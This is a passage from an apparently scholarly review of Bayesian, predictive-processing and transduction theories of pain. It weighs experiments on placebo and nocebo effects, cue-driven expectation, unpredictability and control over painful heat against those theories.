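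Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, simulated the problem. Their simulated patient is either injured or healthy and does not know which. A demanding activity, such as going out for groceries, gains 100 points if the patient is healthy and loses 400 if injured. Rest gains 100 if the patient is injured and loses 100 if healthy. If *b* is the probability of injury as the patient sees it, the expected scores are:

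activity = 100 × (1 − b) − 400 × b = 100 − 500b

rest = 100 × b − 100 × (1 − b) = 200b − 100

These are equal when *b* is about 0.29. A patient who has to choose at once should therefore rest if there is a 30 per cent chance that the injury remains, even though it has probably healed.

The patient can also put off the choice and gather evidence. Testing the injured part, for example by trying to walk on a broken leg, loses the patient 4 points if the injury is still there. Waiting has a very small penalty but is much less informative. In a test, the average readings for injury and health differ by one standard deviation of the noise, compared with only a sixth of that during a wait, so the patient would have to wait about 36 times to learn as much as from one test. This gives a reason for the common habit of prodding a sore place, since a little pain now can prevent a serious mistake.

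Mahajan and colleagues then simulated patients who had already healed. When the penalty for a test was 4 points, the patients tested themselves and correctly concluded that they were healthy. When it was 16, they waited instead, believed they were injured for longer, and more often ended up resting. They were making the best choices given the penalties, so chronic pain could develop this way without irrational fear. However, Mahajan and colleagues set the points rather arbitrarily, did not let injuries heal or worsen during a run, and have not yet fitted the model to patients. They do mention one suggestive finding, that people with sciatica who also have muscle weakness, a worse symptom, tend to recover better, perhaps because returning strength gives them a clear sign that they are healing.

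### A report on the body or a demand for action

For simplicity, Mahajan and colleagues equate lasting pain with *b*, the belief that the body is injured, so pain reflects the state of the body, as it does in the perceptual accounts. They add that pain might instead follow the value of the patient's situation, meaning how well things are likely to go given what the patient can do. The two possibilities can be distinguished when someone gets a chance to find out more, because this immediately improves the person's prospects but leaves the belief in injury unchanged until the evidence arrives. If pain falls before the evidence arrives, it follows value. The relief experiment that Seymour cites favours the value account, though not decisively, because a perceptual theorist could say that looking for relief draws attention from the pain and makes the nociceptive signal less precise.

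People with pain asymbolia say they are in pain, often intense pain, but seem to feel no urge to protect themselves. This is a problem for the view that pain is a demand for protective action. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, describes a classic patient who hardly reacted when examiners pricked, pinched or struck her, and who never tried to avoid it. The philosopher Colin Klein suggests that these patients are detached from their pain, as if it belonged to someone else. Gerrans develops this into an active-inference account in which the brain models a self that is both the source of bodily signals and the thing to protect. These patients have damage to the posterior insula, which integrates the bodily signals that this model depends on.

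People who have had a lobotomy for chronic pain, by contrast, report pain as intense as before and flinch at least as much, but it no longer troubles them. A person can therefore keep reflexive protection while no longer caring about the injury, so "demand for action" has to cover at least these two things. The perceptual account better explains how asymbolic patients can still report intense pain, but it is worse at explaining why pain should depend on whether a person can do anything about it.

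### Whether a brain is enough

Everyone in this debate accepts that hormones and immune cells affect pain, but they disagree about whether these are part of pain itself. Seymour and colleagues treat inflammatory molecules in the blood as evidence from which the brain infers an injury. On that view, a brain that received the same evidence by some other means should reach the same conclusion. For Kiverstein and colleagues, the immune system does some of the inferring, so a model of the brain alone, including a brain emulation, would leave out part of what pain is.

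Their main argument is that the nervous, endocrine and immune systems constantly influence one another. This is a good reason to include the body's effects in any model of pain, although it does not show that those systems are part of the experience. The brain also depends on the lungs from minute to minute, but few people would say that breathing is part of seeing. Markov blankets do not determine which system is in pain either, because a theorist can draw one around a cell, a brain or a person, and Kiverstein and colleagues allow that groups of organisms may have them too.

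### Testing the embodied theory

Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, argue that predictive processing is too flexible to test. Even the hierarchical version, which puts some limits on how a brain could implement it, can be adjusted to fit any mental phenomenon, including phenomena that do not exist. The embodied theory can be adjusted in more places because it puts predictions in every cell. Whether a hormone increases or reduces pain, a theorist can explain the result by saying that the hormone raised or lowered the precision of the error signals.

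Defenders of predictive processing often reply that it is a framework, and that scientists test the specific models they build with it. Miłkowski and Litwin agree that it is a framework, but conclude that it therefore shouldn't count as a unifying theory. The reply is more convincing for the simulation of injury than for the embodied theory, because only the simulation has numbers that patients' behaviour could contradict.

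Kiverstein and colleagues respond to a related objection from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that predictive and traditional models use equivalent information, so the available evidence cannot decide between them. They reply that her argument depends on assigning predictions and errors to different cells, as most predictive theories do. The error cells then receive an ordinary sensory signal, just as in a traditional model. If the same cell both predicts and computes the error, they say, no such signal remains. They also defend Markov blankets against the charge of confusing a modelling tool with a real boundary. Their defence openly assumes that living things really do reduce prediction error to keep themselves stable.

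A transduction theorist would reject that assumption, and it is hard to see which recording from a nociceptor would settle the question. If the cell responded to changes in temperature but not to steady warmth, Kiverstein and colleagues could call its response a prediction error. However, a sensor that simply adapts to constant stimulation would behave the same way.

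## The case that pain involves no inference

In *Pain without inference*, the philosopher Laurenz Casser (2024) argues that the usual reasons for attributing unconscious inference to vision do not apply to pain, so scientists have no good reason to attribute it to pain. Similarly, we can explain everything a thermostat does by saying that it turns on the heating when a room falls below 20 degrees. An engineer could also describe it as predicting 20 degrees and correcting the error, but this more complex description isn't needed.

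Casser sets a fairly demanding standard for inference. An inference must move from one representation to another, where a representation is a state that stands for something, such as damage to the hand. The move must follow a rule, such as a rule of logic or Bayes' theorem, and it must respond to reasons, so that relevant evidence can change the conclusion. Association doesn't meet this standard. If a dentist's drill has hurt you often enough, the sound alone may make you wince, but you have inferred nothing if the sound and the pain are linked only because they occurred together.

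Nobody can observe an unconscious inference directly, so the case for one depends on what it would explain. Casser accepts, for the sake of argument, that six phenomena reveal inference in vision, touch and hearing, then looks for each of them in pain.

### Six arguments from perception

Underdetermination means that one sensory signal could have several causes. When you feel touch on the outer sides of your index and middle fingers, the cause could be one object or two. A single object rarely touches both outer sides, so the brain assumes there are two. If you cross those fingers, one pencil can touch both outer sides, and you may feel two pencils.

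In an earlier paper, *Is pain modular?*, Casser and Clarke argued that pain faces the same problem. Many nociceptors respond to heat, pressure and chemicals alike, so their activity doesn't identify the kind of injury. The best response can also depend on the situation. For example, someone with a broken bone should rest if they are at home, but not if they are on a battlefield.

Casser has since changed his mind. The argument works only if the pain system faces this ambiguity, needs to resolve it and succeeds, and he doubts all three. Researchers know too little about what determines pain to say that the signals underdetermine it. People generally cannot tell pain caused by heat from pain caused by pressure, and they have little need to, because they should pull away and guard the injury in either case. Pain also tracks injury poorly. In a 1982 study by Melzack and colleagues, 37 per cent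 of emergency patients felt no pain when they were injured, although many were at home or at work and had no danger to escape.

These failures are weak evidence against inference, because an inference can be wrong, as with the two pencils. Ambiguity about whether there is any injury also matters more than ambiguity about its cause. Klein (2023), in *Transduction, Calibration, and the Penetrability of Pain*, notes that nociceptors can fire when someone lifts a heavy weight or gets into a hot bath, so some process has to distinguish the bath from a scald. But Casser could reply that a fixed mechanism might do this by combining nociceptor activity with, say, heart rate or adrenaline, without representing the situation.

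Illusions are evidence of inference because they seem to occur when one of the brain's assumptions fails. The best candidate in pain is the thermal grill, a row of alternating warm and cool bars. Each bar is painless alone, but touching warm and cool bars at the same time produces a burning pain if their temperatures differ by at least 20°C. Casser suggests that the mistake occurs in the sense of temperature. When the index and ring fingers rest on something warm and the middle finger on something neutral, the middle finger feels warm too. The brain might similarly misjudge the grill as very hot, and the pain system might only be reacting to that estimate. This is only a hypothesis, and the finger experiment doesn't explain why a mixture of warm and cool should feel hotter than either.

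Theorists of perception also explain cue combination as inference. For pain, Tabor and colleagues give the example of the red light that made a cold stimulus hurt more. Casser objects that the light may have changed only how people rated the pain. He adds that a red light is no reason to think a hand is more damaged, so any real effect on pain would be an association rather than an inference. Tabor and colleagues could answer that red things are hot more often than blue things, so the colour is evidence of heat. A learned correlation can be both an association and a reason, so the definition of inference does not settle whether this case is one.

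Casser and Clarke had a better example, mirror therapy for phantom limb pain. The patient looks at a reflection of the intact limb, which appears where the missing one seems to be, and some patients report relief. Casser and Clarke suggested that seeing a healthy limb contradicts the pain system's conclusion that the limb is damaged. Casser now replies that several larger trials found no significant benefit, and he offers another explanation for the patients who do improve. Some feel that the missing hand is clenched so tightly that its nails dig into the palm, and with the mirror they can feel it open. Vision may therefore correct the sense of the limb's position, and the pain may stop because the hand no longer seems clenched.

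Cognitive penetration is the influence of beliefs, desires and expectations on perception. Placebo hypoalgesia looks like an example. Casser lists several ways an expectation of relief could change people's ratings without changing their pain. They may judge their pain against a lower starting point, give too much weight to the moments when it was mild, or report what they hope or what they think the experimenter wants. Where the pain itself changes, he says, conditioning may be enough to explain it. For example, after repeated doses of morphine, an inert substance can produce morphine-like relief.

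Casser's last two arguments concern stability. Perceptual constancy makes a bowl look the same colour all over even when half of it is in shadow, and invariance lets people recognise a face from an angle they have never seen. Casser knows of no established counterpart to either in pain. A pain that kept the same intensity while the nociceptive signal fluctuated would be an example of constancy. People with migraine may recognise an attack as it begins, which might suggest invariance, but this could be a judgement about a pain they already feel. Both arguments rest on a lack of known examples, and Casser allows that someone may yet find a convincing one.

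### Pain as a kind of transduction

Casser proposes instead that pain is a form of transduction. An inferential system adds information it already has, so its output contains more information than its input, whereas a pressure receptor in the skin only converts the signal it receives. Casser thinks pain is closer to the receptor, although the pain system sometimes takes its input directly from the body, as when someone touches a hot stove, and sometimes from perception, as in his explanation of the thermal grill.

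Casser concedes a lot with this qualification, because it allows inference to help cause pain. If the sense of touch wrongly infers that a surface is scalding and this triggers pain, then inference has contributed to the pain, even if Casser is right that none took place inside the pain system. The trigger doesn't have to be nociceptive either, since he explains the pain of a clenched phantom hand by a mistaken estimate of the hand's position. Someone can therefore deny that pain involves inference and still accept that pain can occur without a nociceptive signal.

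Klein treats everything from the nociceptors up to and including the dorsal horn as a single transducer, whose sensitivity the brain can adjust. He calls this adjustment transducer calibration and compares the transducer to his USB microphone. The computer can mute the microphone or change its gain, and the microphone contains complicated electronics, but for the computer's purposes it is still just the device that turns sound into data. Similarly, a belief can change how strongly the dorsal horn passes on signals from the body without becoming part of what those signals represent.

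One objection is that transducers are too simple to be controlled in this way. Klein replies that the dorsal horn is itself a complicated processor. He estimates that in rats its local neurons outnumber those that project to the brain by about thirty to one. It is also not strange for thoughts to affect the spinal cord, since they do so whenever someone decides to pick up a cup.

The adjustment is constant, which answers another objection, that it is only attention under a new name. Attention comes and goes, whereas the "ON" and "OFF" cells in the medulla are always active, so there is no normal, unadjusted pain signal for the brain to modify occasionally. Klein thinks constant adjustment is useful because an injury can damage the nerves that signal it. It also prevents conflicting responses. Pain signals spread to many parts of the brain, and if each adjusted them separately, one might respond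 strongly to an injury while another did not respond.

### Pain that resists knowledge

People with phantom limb pain know that the limb is gone, and it still hurts. Klein compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. A strong desire for the pain to stop doesn't help either. Casser and Clarke add that a person can see that a paper cut has barely broken the skin and think that it shouldn't hurt so much, but feel no relief. They believe the thermal grill also causes burning pain even in people who know it is harmless, but they say they know of no systematic study and rely on what a colleague told them.

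These cases are a problem for any theory in which all of a person's beliefs can contribute to the estimate of threat, because a patient's certainty that the arm is missing would then count as evidence and should outweigh almost anything else. Casser and Clarke think some Bayesian accounts, including Ongaro and Kaptchuk's, come close to being theories of this kind.

But the same cases do not count against inference in general, and Casser and Clarke originally used them to argue that pain involves a particular kind of inference. On their view, pain comes from one or more modules, which are systems that draw conclusions using only their own stored information. A module's stored assumptions work as priors, and conscious beliefs cannot change them. Helmholtz made the same point about the patch of light that appears when you press on your eye. A patient's low-level prior might still include an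 arm, even if the patient knows the arm is gone.

Another reply from predictive-processing theorists is that beliefs do reach the pain system but signals from lower levels outweigh them. Casser and Clarke call this ad hoc. They say the reply has at least some support in vision, where people's expectations may influence whether they see a duck or a rabbit in a drawing that can switch between the two. They know of no pain that switches between two interpretations in this way.

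The inferential account still has to explain why a false belief that a pill is a painkiller can relieve pain, when a true belief that an arm is missing cannot relieve phantom pain in it. If theorists decide only after each result whether beliefs could change the relevant prior, the account can fit any result. Klein offers a partial answer based on anatomy. Nearly any belief might bear on whether a person is safe, but its influence has to pass through the periaqueductal gray and the medulla, and he expects this bottleneck to weight beliefs by their value for survival. This explains why people cannot simply think their way out of pain, but it doesn't predict which beliefs will relieve it.

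Shevlin and Friesen, in *Pain, placebo, and cognitive penetration*, suggest more specifically that pain works partly as a demand for action, so it can subside once a person believes they have taken the right action. Someone who swallows a supposed painkiller has this belief, but someone who merely knows that the pain is useless does not. They call the idea highly speculative, and also cite evidence that placebos can relieve pain in patients who know they are taking placebos. Those patients cannot believe they have taken a real painkiller, though they may believe that taking a placebo helps.

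### Whether beliefs enter into pain

The debate about cognitive penetration began with vision. If two tennis fans disagree about whether a serve clipped the net, their loyalties may have changed what they saw, or only how they judged it. If loyalties can change what people see, perception is a less neutral source of evidence. Not every influence of thought on experience raises this problem. Worrying about a deadline might bring on a migraine that makes someone see bright shapes, but the shapes have nothing to do with the deadline.

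Shevlin and Friesen therefore define radical cognitive penetration as a case where a belief or desire changes experience over a short time, without working through attention, and its content is meaningfully related to the change. They argue that some placebo effects qualify. In a 2001 study of patients recovering from chest surgery, those who received a painkiller from a hidden machine needed a 50 per cent higher dose than those who saw it given. Shevlin and Friesen accept that biased reporting and conditioning contribute to placebo effects but doubt that these fully explain them. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, can prevent placebo relief, which would be hard to explain if patients were only reporting less pain out of politeness.

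Gligorov (2017), in *Don’t Worry, This Will Only Hurt A Bit*, reaches a similar conclusion. She considers whether objections that the psychologists Firestone and Scholl raised to supposed cases of penetration in vision also apply to pain. They argued that many such cases involve changes in attention or judgement and leave visual processing unchanged. Gligorov answers that in the pain experiments the stimulus stayed the same and people rated only its intensity, so they could not have switched to judging some other feature of the pain. Brain scans also showed changes at several stages of the pathway, including the spinal cord, which she argues is too early for a change of judgement.

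Casser and Clarke draw the opposite conclusion from effects in the spinal cord. They think these effects change the pain system's input, much as closing your eyes changes what your visual system receives. Gligorov therefore finds the case for penetration stronger the earlier a placebo acts, while Casser and Clarke find it weaker. All three agree about where the effect occurs but disagree about where pain processing begins. Klein places the start of processing after the dorsal horn, which is why he describes these effects as calibration. He allows for other influences on pain, such as biased decisions about how strong a stimulus was.

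Skrzypulec argues in *Pain: Modularity and Cognitive Constitution* that the mechanisms that handle beliefs about treatment are part of the pain system, not separate from it. In a note, he raises a doubt that matters more for the Bayesian account. If a man with a burnt hand takes a painkiller, he has a reason to expect less pain but no reason to think his hand is less damaged. If pain is an estimate of damage, the pill shouldn't change it. Büchel and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that the brain estimates pain itself. Defenders of the threat view need to add something, such as a learned assumption that treatment makes an injury less dangerous.

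### A difference of mechanism or of wording

Some of the dispute is about words. Casser excludes associations from inference, but a Bayesian can treat conditioning as the way the brain learns a prior. He also assigns the inferences behind the thermal grill to touch, while someone with a broader idea of the pain system could assign them to pain. Klein's position is closer still to the Bayesian one. He suggests that the descending pathways calibrate pain by "dynamically weighting different lines of information", which is nearly a definition of precision weighting. In his example, a builder sees that a nail has gone through his boot, which gives the brain a good reason to turn up other signals from the foot. Turning them up is a response to reasons, although for Klein the reasoning happens elsewhere and only its result reaches the spinal cord.

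The two accounts still differ, because a volume knob multiplies the signal, whereas the gain in predictive coding multiplies the prediction error. Turning down a volume knob can therefore only reduce pain, but lowering the gain in predictive coding can increase it. For example, the man with the burnt hand expects 80 and receives a signal of 40. If the gain drops from 0.8 to 0.2, his pain rises from 48 to 72 because the signal does less to correct his expectation.

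The accounts also differ in how pain should change with the stimulus. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare the man's pain after a frightening message, which makes him expect 80, and a reassuring one, which makes him expect 20. In the Bayesian columns, the expectation has a weight of 0.2. In the other columns, the message acts as a volume knob, multiplying the signal by 1.2 if it is frightening and by 0.9 if it is reassuring. These settings make the two accounts agree when the signal is 40.

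| Signal | Bayesian: expects 80 | Bayesian: expects 20 | Gap | Volume knob at 1.2 | Volume knob at 0.9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 40 | 48 | 36 | 12 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| 60 | 64 | 52 | 12 | 72 | 54 | 18 |

An experiment needs more than one strength of stimulus to distinguish the two accounts. The simple Bayesian model predicts the same gap between the messages at every strength, while the volume-knob account predicts a gap that grows with the stimulus. But Klein does not commit himself to a pure multiplier, and a transducer that could also add a fixed amount to the signal would produce the Bayesian pattern. A Bayesian model in which the brain can reject implausible expectations would also predict a smaller gap when the signal is far from what the person expects. The test is therefore useful only if both sides state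 their formulas beforehand.

Another test is whether pain responds to reasons. An experimenter could repeat Colloca and Benedetti's training with the green light and then tell the volunteers that the current had been secretly lowered. If the pain system uses what people believe, the placebo effect should disappear at once. The effect should last at least a while if it comes from an association, but also if it comes from a prior in a module that beliefs can't reach. Disappearance would therefore be more informative than persistence, provided that the pain itself had changed and not just the ratings. Shevlin and Friesen cite experiments in which telling people to expect more pain overrode a conditioned placebo effect, which suggests that association is not the whole explanation.

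The predictions differ most in the top row of the table, where there is no signal. A pure gain control would have nothing to amplify, but the Bayesian formula still gives some pain. Pain without a signal would count against a pure gain control, but it would not refute Casser, because he allows a mistaken perception to trigger pain. Klein could also reply that touch or background nerve activity had supplied a signal, so an experimenter would have to rule out those sources as well as activity in nociceptors.

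## Does expectation change pain as the model predicts?

Both the Bayesian account and a gain control allow expectation to change the pain of a real noxious stimulus. Evidence that could distinguish them includes how the change depends on the strength of the stimulus and on how certain people are about what is coming.

### The size of the effect

*Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in the same 104 healthy volunteers. An electrode on the forearm delivered a weak, painless current that had no effect on pain, but the experimenters said that its frequency could increase pain, reduce it or leave it unchanged. A red cross on a screen meant more pain, green meant less, and yellow meant no change. After each cross, the volunteers felt 20 seconds of heat near the electrode. In training, the experimenters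 secretly made the heat stronger after a red cross and weaker after a green one, twelve times each. In the test, the heat was the same after every cross, at a temperature that should have felt like about 60 out of 100.

People still rated it 11.3 points higher after a red cross than after a yellow one, and 4.2 points lower after a green one. A week later, 98 of them took the test again without more training, and the differences were 8.9 and 4.6 points.

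The weighted-average formula can turn these figures into a rough estimate of how much the expectation counted. If pain after a yellow cross matches the signal from the skin, then:

change in pain = weight on prior × (expected level − signal level)

Kunkel and colleagues did not ask people how much pain they expected on the 100-point scale. The simplest assumption is that people expected what they had felt in training. Compared with yellow, their training ratings were 33.1 points higher after red and 23.2 points lower after green.

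| Cross | Difference in training | Effect in first test | Implied weight | Effect a week later | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (nocebo) | 33.1 | 11.3 | 0.34 | 8.9 | 0.27 |
| Green (placebo) | 23.2 | 4.2 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.20 |

On these figures, the signal counted for much more than the expectation. In Colloca and Benedetti's experiment with the green light, the implied weight on the expectation was between 0.5 and 0.7. A Bayesian could explain the difference after the fact by saying that 20 seconds of heat gives the brain more evidence than a brief shock does. The weights also depend on what we assume people expected. The experimenters had chosen the training temperatures to feel like 80 and 40, which are equally far from 60. If people expected those levels, the weights in the first test would be 0.56 and 0.21.

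A gain control fits the first test just as well. If the ordinary heat felt like 60, then multiplying it by 1.19 after a red cross and by 0.93 after a green one gives the same results. Because the test used only one strength of heat, it cannot distinguish the two accounts.

### Why expecting more pain has a larger effect

Bayes' rule does not give bad expectations more weight than good ones. Kunkel and colleagues predicted in a preregistered study that bad expectations would have a stronger effect, but they based this on earlier experiments and on evolution, since an animal usually loses less by wrongly expecting harm than by wrongly expecting safety.

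In a Bayesian account, the red cross may have produced a more precise prior. Alternatively, both priors could have had the same weight, and people believed less in the relief. With a weight of 0.34 on both sides, they would have expected the green cross to reduce pain by about 12 points, roughly half the reduction they had felt in training. But when the experimenters asked after training, people said they expected more improvement from the green cross than worsening from the red one.

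Anchisi and Zanon's decision step lets the brain choose a higher level of pain when underestimating damage would be the worse mistake. This bias towards caution could explain the difference in ratings only if it were stronger after a red cross than after a yellow one, which is again an assumption a theorist has to add. A constant bias would raise pain after both crosses and cancel out when the experimenters subtracted one rating from the other.

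People's stated expectations also failed to predict how strongly they responded. In the first test, the correlation between expectation and effect was 0.10 for placebo and 0.17 for nocebo, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that the question format may explain this, because they asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much improvement or worsening they expected from the treatment, instead of how much pain they expected. Another possible reason is that the effect in the formula depends on the weight as well as the expectation, and two people who expect the same thing may weight it differently. The prior may also be unconscious. If stated expectations are such a poor guide to the prior, nobody can use them to check the implied weights in the table.

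Past experience was a somewhat better predictor. The relief people felt in training predicted their placebo effect in the first test, which in turn predicted their effect a week later. Kunkel and colleagues see this as support for Bayesian inference, in which recent evidence should count for more because it is more likely to reflect how things are now. The same pattern would also appear if some people were consistently more responsive than others over the week.

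The model has more trouble explaining why the effects last. In the first test, people received ten bursts of ordinary heat after each cross, and each burst should have revised their expectation. If each posterior becomes the next prior, as in the example of the burnt hand, the average nocebo effect should fall from 11.3 points in the first test to about 4 a week later, and the placebo effect from 4.2 points to about 1. The effects measured a week later were 8.9 and 4.6 points. The model can fit these results better if the brain learns from the pain it produces instead of from the incoming signal, because the extra pain felt after a red cross then partly confirms the expectation that caused it. But the brain would then be counting its own expectation as new evidence, which violates Bayes' rule.

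### Red and blue

The best-known result in this literature comes from Moseley and Arntz (2007), in *The context of a noxious stimulus affects the pain it evokes*. They touched volunteers on the hand for half a second with a metal rod at −20°C while showing them either a red cue, which stood for hot and more damaging, or a blue cue, which stood for cold and less damaging. On an 11-point scale, people rated the pain about 3 points more intense and 3.5 points more unpleasant with the red cue than with the blue. The cues needed no training, yet their effect was far larger than the one Kunkel and colleagues found.

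Tabor and colleagues proposed their Bayesian reading of this experiment ten years later. It explains the main result, but so would almost any theory in which meaning affects pain. It fits some of the details less well. With the red cue, the rod hurt about 0.9 points more when people looked towards it than when they looked away. If looking at the hand gives the brain more precise information about it, the misleading colour should have had less effect, and the pain should have been lower.

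It is also unclear whether the effect depended on red meaning "hot". *Red induces hyperalgesia and white induces hypoalgesia regardless of pain modality* describes an earlier experiment with electric shocks, which are neither hot nor cold, in which red also increased pain more than blue or green did. Five of the six colours in that experiment, including blue but not green, increased pain compared with no colour. Red might signal danger in general, which would fit the view that pain is an estimate of threat, but it is less obvious what threat blue would signal.

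### Weak stimuli, strong stimuli and large mismatches

Comparing the simple Bayesian model with a volume knob requires varying the strength of the stimulus. In *Boundary effects of expectation in human pain perception* (2019), Hird, Charalambous and colleagues gave electric shocks of varying strength to the back of the hand in two groups, of 31 and 30 people. Before each shock, a screen showed a number from 2 to 8 to forecast how much it would hurt. Half of the forecasts were right. The others were a 2 or an 8, followed by a shock that didn't match the forecast.

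The regression for the first group implies that, at the start of the session, raising the forecast from 2 to 8 increased pain by about 1.6 points for the weakest shock and 2.3 for the strongest. The simple Bayesian model predicts the same increase for both. A pure volume knob, which only multiplies the signal, would make the increase four times as large for the strongest shock, because that shock was four times the weakest on the pain scale. The result falls between these predictions and would fit a transducer that could both multiply the signal and add to it.

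Hird and colleagues were testing something else, the idea that people stop relying on a forecast once it is too far from what they feel. They predicted that the forecast's pull on pain would grow with the mismatch up to a tipping point and then shrink. Both groups gave a curve of roughly this kind, and Hird and colleagues had published their plan for the second group before collecting the data. In that group, when people expected an 8, the forecast raised the pain by about 0.7 points if the shock was four levels weaker than expected, but by only 0.4 if it was six levels weaker. (These figures come from rounded coefficients and are approximate.)

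This counts as a successful prediction for theories in which the brain can reject a cue, such as Tabor and colleagues'. The prediction was fairly loose, because Hird and colleagues specified the shape of the curve in advance but not the size of mismatch at which it should turn. The evidence is also weaker for shocks that were stronger than expected. In the first group, the coefficients imply that the forecast's effect was still growing at the largest mismatch. Hird and colleagues also point out that the largest mismatches of that kind always involved the strongest shocks, which attract the most attention and may override a forecast for that reason alone. They suggest keeping the shock constant and varying only the forecast.

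Near the pain threshold, the results conflict. In *Cue-based modulation of pain stimulus expectation*, a report whose methods reviewers had approved in advance, people called a medium heat painful in 22.8 per cent of trials after a cue for strong heat but only 9.7 per cent after a cue for weak heat, which is the usual shift towards the expectation. *Inverted Perceptual Judgment of Nociceptive Stimuli at Threshold Level following Inconsistent Cues* reports that people judged threshold-level stimuli in the opposite direction to a misleading cue. A weighted average of the expectation and the signal can't produce that result, because it always lies between the two. Rejecting the cue can't either, since that would only return the pain to the level of the signal.

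People can also learn what a cue means by association, without being told, but the effects on pain are then small. In *Classically conditioned modulation of pain depends on stimulus intensity*, Harvie, Poolman and colleagues (2022) gave 40 volunteers virtual-reality headsets that showed either a forest or an indoor scene. The volunteers received painful shocks to the foot in one scene and harmless vibrations in the other. Harvie and colleagues then gave the same set of shocks in both scenes and analysed the 30 people who had felt enough pain during the learning phase.

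The strongest test shocks hurt 0.4 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10, in the place that people associated with pain, but there was no detectable difference for the medium or weak shocks. Harvie and colleagues had predicted the opposite, on the Bayesian argument that a cue should have more influence when the competing signal is weak. The simple formula with fixed weights fits no better, because it predicts an equal effect at all three strengths. The best fit is a model in which the cue amplifies the signal, like a volume knob. The test was not entirely fair, though, because people rated the weak shocks at 1.8, below the 3 that marked the first sign of pain, so there was no pain for the cue to increase.

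The small size of the effect is also a problem for the model. Before the test shocks, people rated their expectation of pain at 7.5 out of 10 in one place and 1.9 in the other, yet the pain they felt barely differed. A defender could reply that they were rating whether a painful shock would come, not how strong it would be, and that they knew the answer after the first shock. Harvie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that conditioning changes pain by an average of 7.4 points out of 100, and note that clinicians usually consider a change meaningful only if it is at least about 20 points, or 30 per cent. Kunkel and colleagues' nocebo effect was larger than that average, perhaps because they combined training with an explicit warning.

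### Whether certainty matters

Many theories predict that pain will move towards what people expect. A more distinctive test of the Bayesian model is whether a precise expectation moves pain further than a vague one. Two experiments that Brown and colleagues published in 2008 suggested that it does. In one, 15 people received laser heat after cues that either announced its strength or left it uncertain, and the announcements shifted their ratings towards the expected level. In the other, cues influenced pain more when people were more confident about what they expected. But the experimenters did not assign confidence, and the cues' influence could have caused it, because people whose pain happened to follow the cues closely would have had good reason to become confident in them.

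In 2013, Yoshida and colleagues showed people how others had supposedly rated a burst of heat, then gave them the heat. Pain moved towards the average of the ratings, as expected, but it was also higher when the ratings disagreed. The formula predicts no such general increase, because a vaguer expectation should only bring pain closer to the signal. They proposed instead that uncertainty is unpleasant when harm is possible. According to *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* (Botvinik-Nezer, Geuter and colleagues, 2024), a direct replication in 2017 did not find the effect.

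Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a more thorough version with 45 people. Each cue showed ten ratings, supposedly from earlier participants, and the experimenters varied their average and spread separately, much as Büchel and colleagues had asked. After each cue, people rated either the pain of a heat stimulus or the contrast of a flickering checkerboard. Their own ratings moved towards the cue's average in both tasks, even on the last trial, although the cues had never predicted anything.

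When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues analysed heat and checkerboards together, cues with more widely spread ratings led participants to give higher ratings overall, as in Yoshida and colleagues' experiment. The wider spread also weakened the influence of the cue's average, as the Bayesian model predicts. Neither effect was statistically significant for pain alone. The difference between pain and vision was not significant either, so the results don't show that precision matters for vision but not for pain. The estimate for pain had the sign that the model predicts (−0.036, compared with −0.056 for vision), and the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

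In the same experiment, people gave too much weight to the most extreme ratings on the screen when they said what they expected, and for pain they paid particular attention to the lowest. Spreading the ratings out makes the extremes more extreme. An experimenter who uses this kind of cue to change only the precision of an expectation may therefore change its mean as well.

A larger body of evidence comes from studies that compared predictable with unpredictable pain. In *The effect of unpredictability on the perception of pain*, Pavy, Zaman and colleagues combined 73 samples totaling 2,047 healthy adults. They found no overall effect, which counts against the idea that uncertainty generally makes pain worse. But the effect varied with intensity. Weak stimuli tended to hurt more when they were unpredictable, and strong ones tended to hurt less. The difference between unpredictable and predictable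 pain shifted by about 0.3 standard deviations for every 50 points of stimulus intensity on a 100-point scale.

The Bayesian model predicts this result. Someone who doesn't know which stimulus is coming can only expect something in the middle, and that expectation raises weak pain and lowers strong pain. The same pattern could also arise because people who are unsure how to rate something often choose a number near the middle of the scale. The same group concluded from a separate experiment, reported in *Expectations underlie the effects of unpredictable pain* (2024), that unpredictability affects pain through expectations that adjust to earlier pain.

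### Choosing the pain

*Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* (Habermann and Büchel, 2025) tested whether precision has an effect beyond that of ordinary predictability. People received weak, medium or strong heat on the forearm. Either they chose the strength, or a computer chose it and told them, or a computer chose it without telling them. Habermann and Büchel first tested 54 people, then another 59 with better-matched sequences of heat. The table gives the second group's average ratings out of 100.

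| Condition | Weak heat | Strong heat | Difference | Variability of ratings (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person chose | 9.4 | 68.7 | 59.3 | 9.7 |
| Computer chose, person knew | 12.2 | 67.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 |
| Computer chose, person did not know | 18.5 | 65.6 | 47.1 | 14.3 |

When people didn't know how strong the heat would be, their ratings of weak and strong heat were closer together and more variable, as a Bayesian model predicts. But compared with heat they knew about but hadn't chosen, they rated unannounced weak heat 6.3 points more painful and unannounced strong heat only 1.6 points less painful. If they had expected heat halfway between weak and strong, the two changes should have been about equal. They may have expected fairly strong heat whenever they were unsure, or uncertainty itself may have added a little pain, as Yoshida and colleagues proposed.

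The new claim concerns the first two rows, where people knew equally well what was coming. Choosing the heat made ratings slightly less variable and spread them slightly further apart. Habermann and Büchel fitted Bayesian models to the ratings and concluded that control makes an expectation more precise, so no separate mechanism is needed to explain how control changes pain. Both differences are small, and neither was clear in the first group of 54.

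Precision alone also can't explain why the ratings spread apart. If people correctly expect weak heat, the expectation matches the signal, and their average stays the same however precise the expectation is. The model therefore needs something that pulls all ratings towards the middle, such as a general expectation built up over the session. A precise expectation about the next stimulus can then counteract that pull. This addition is reasonable, and psychologists have found a similar pull in judgements of sights and sounds.

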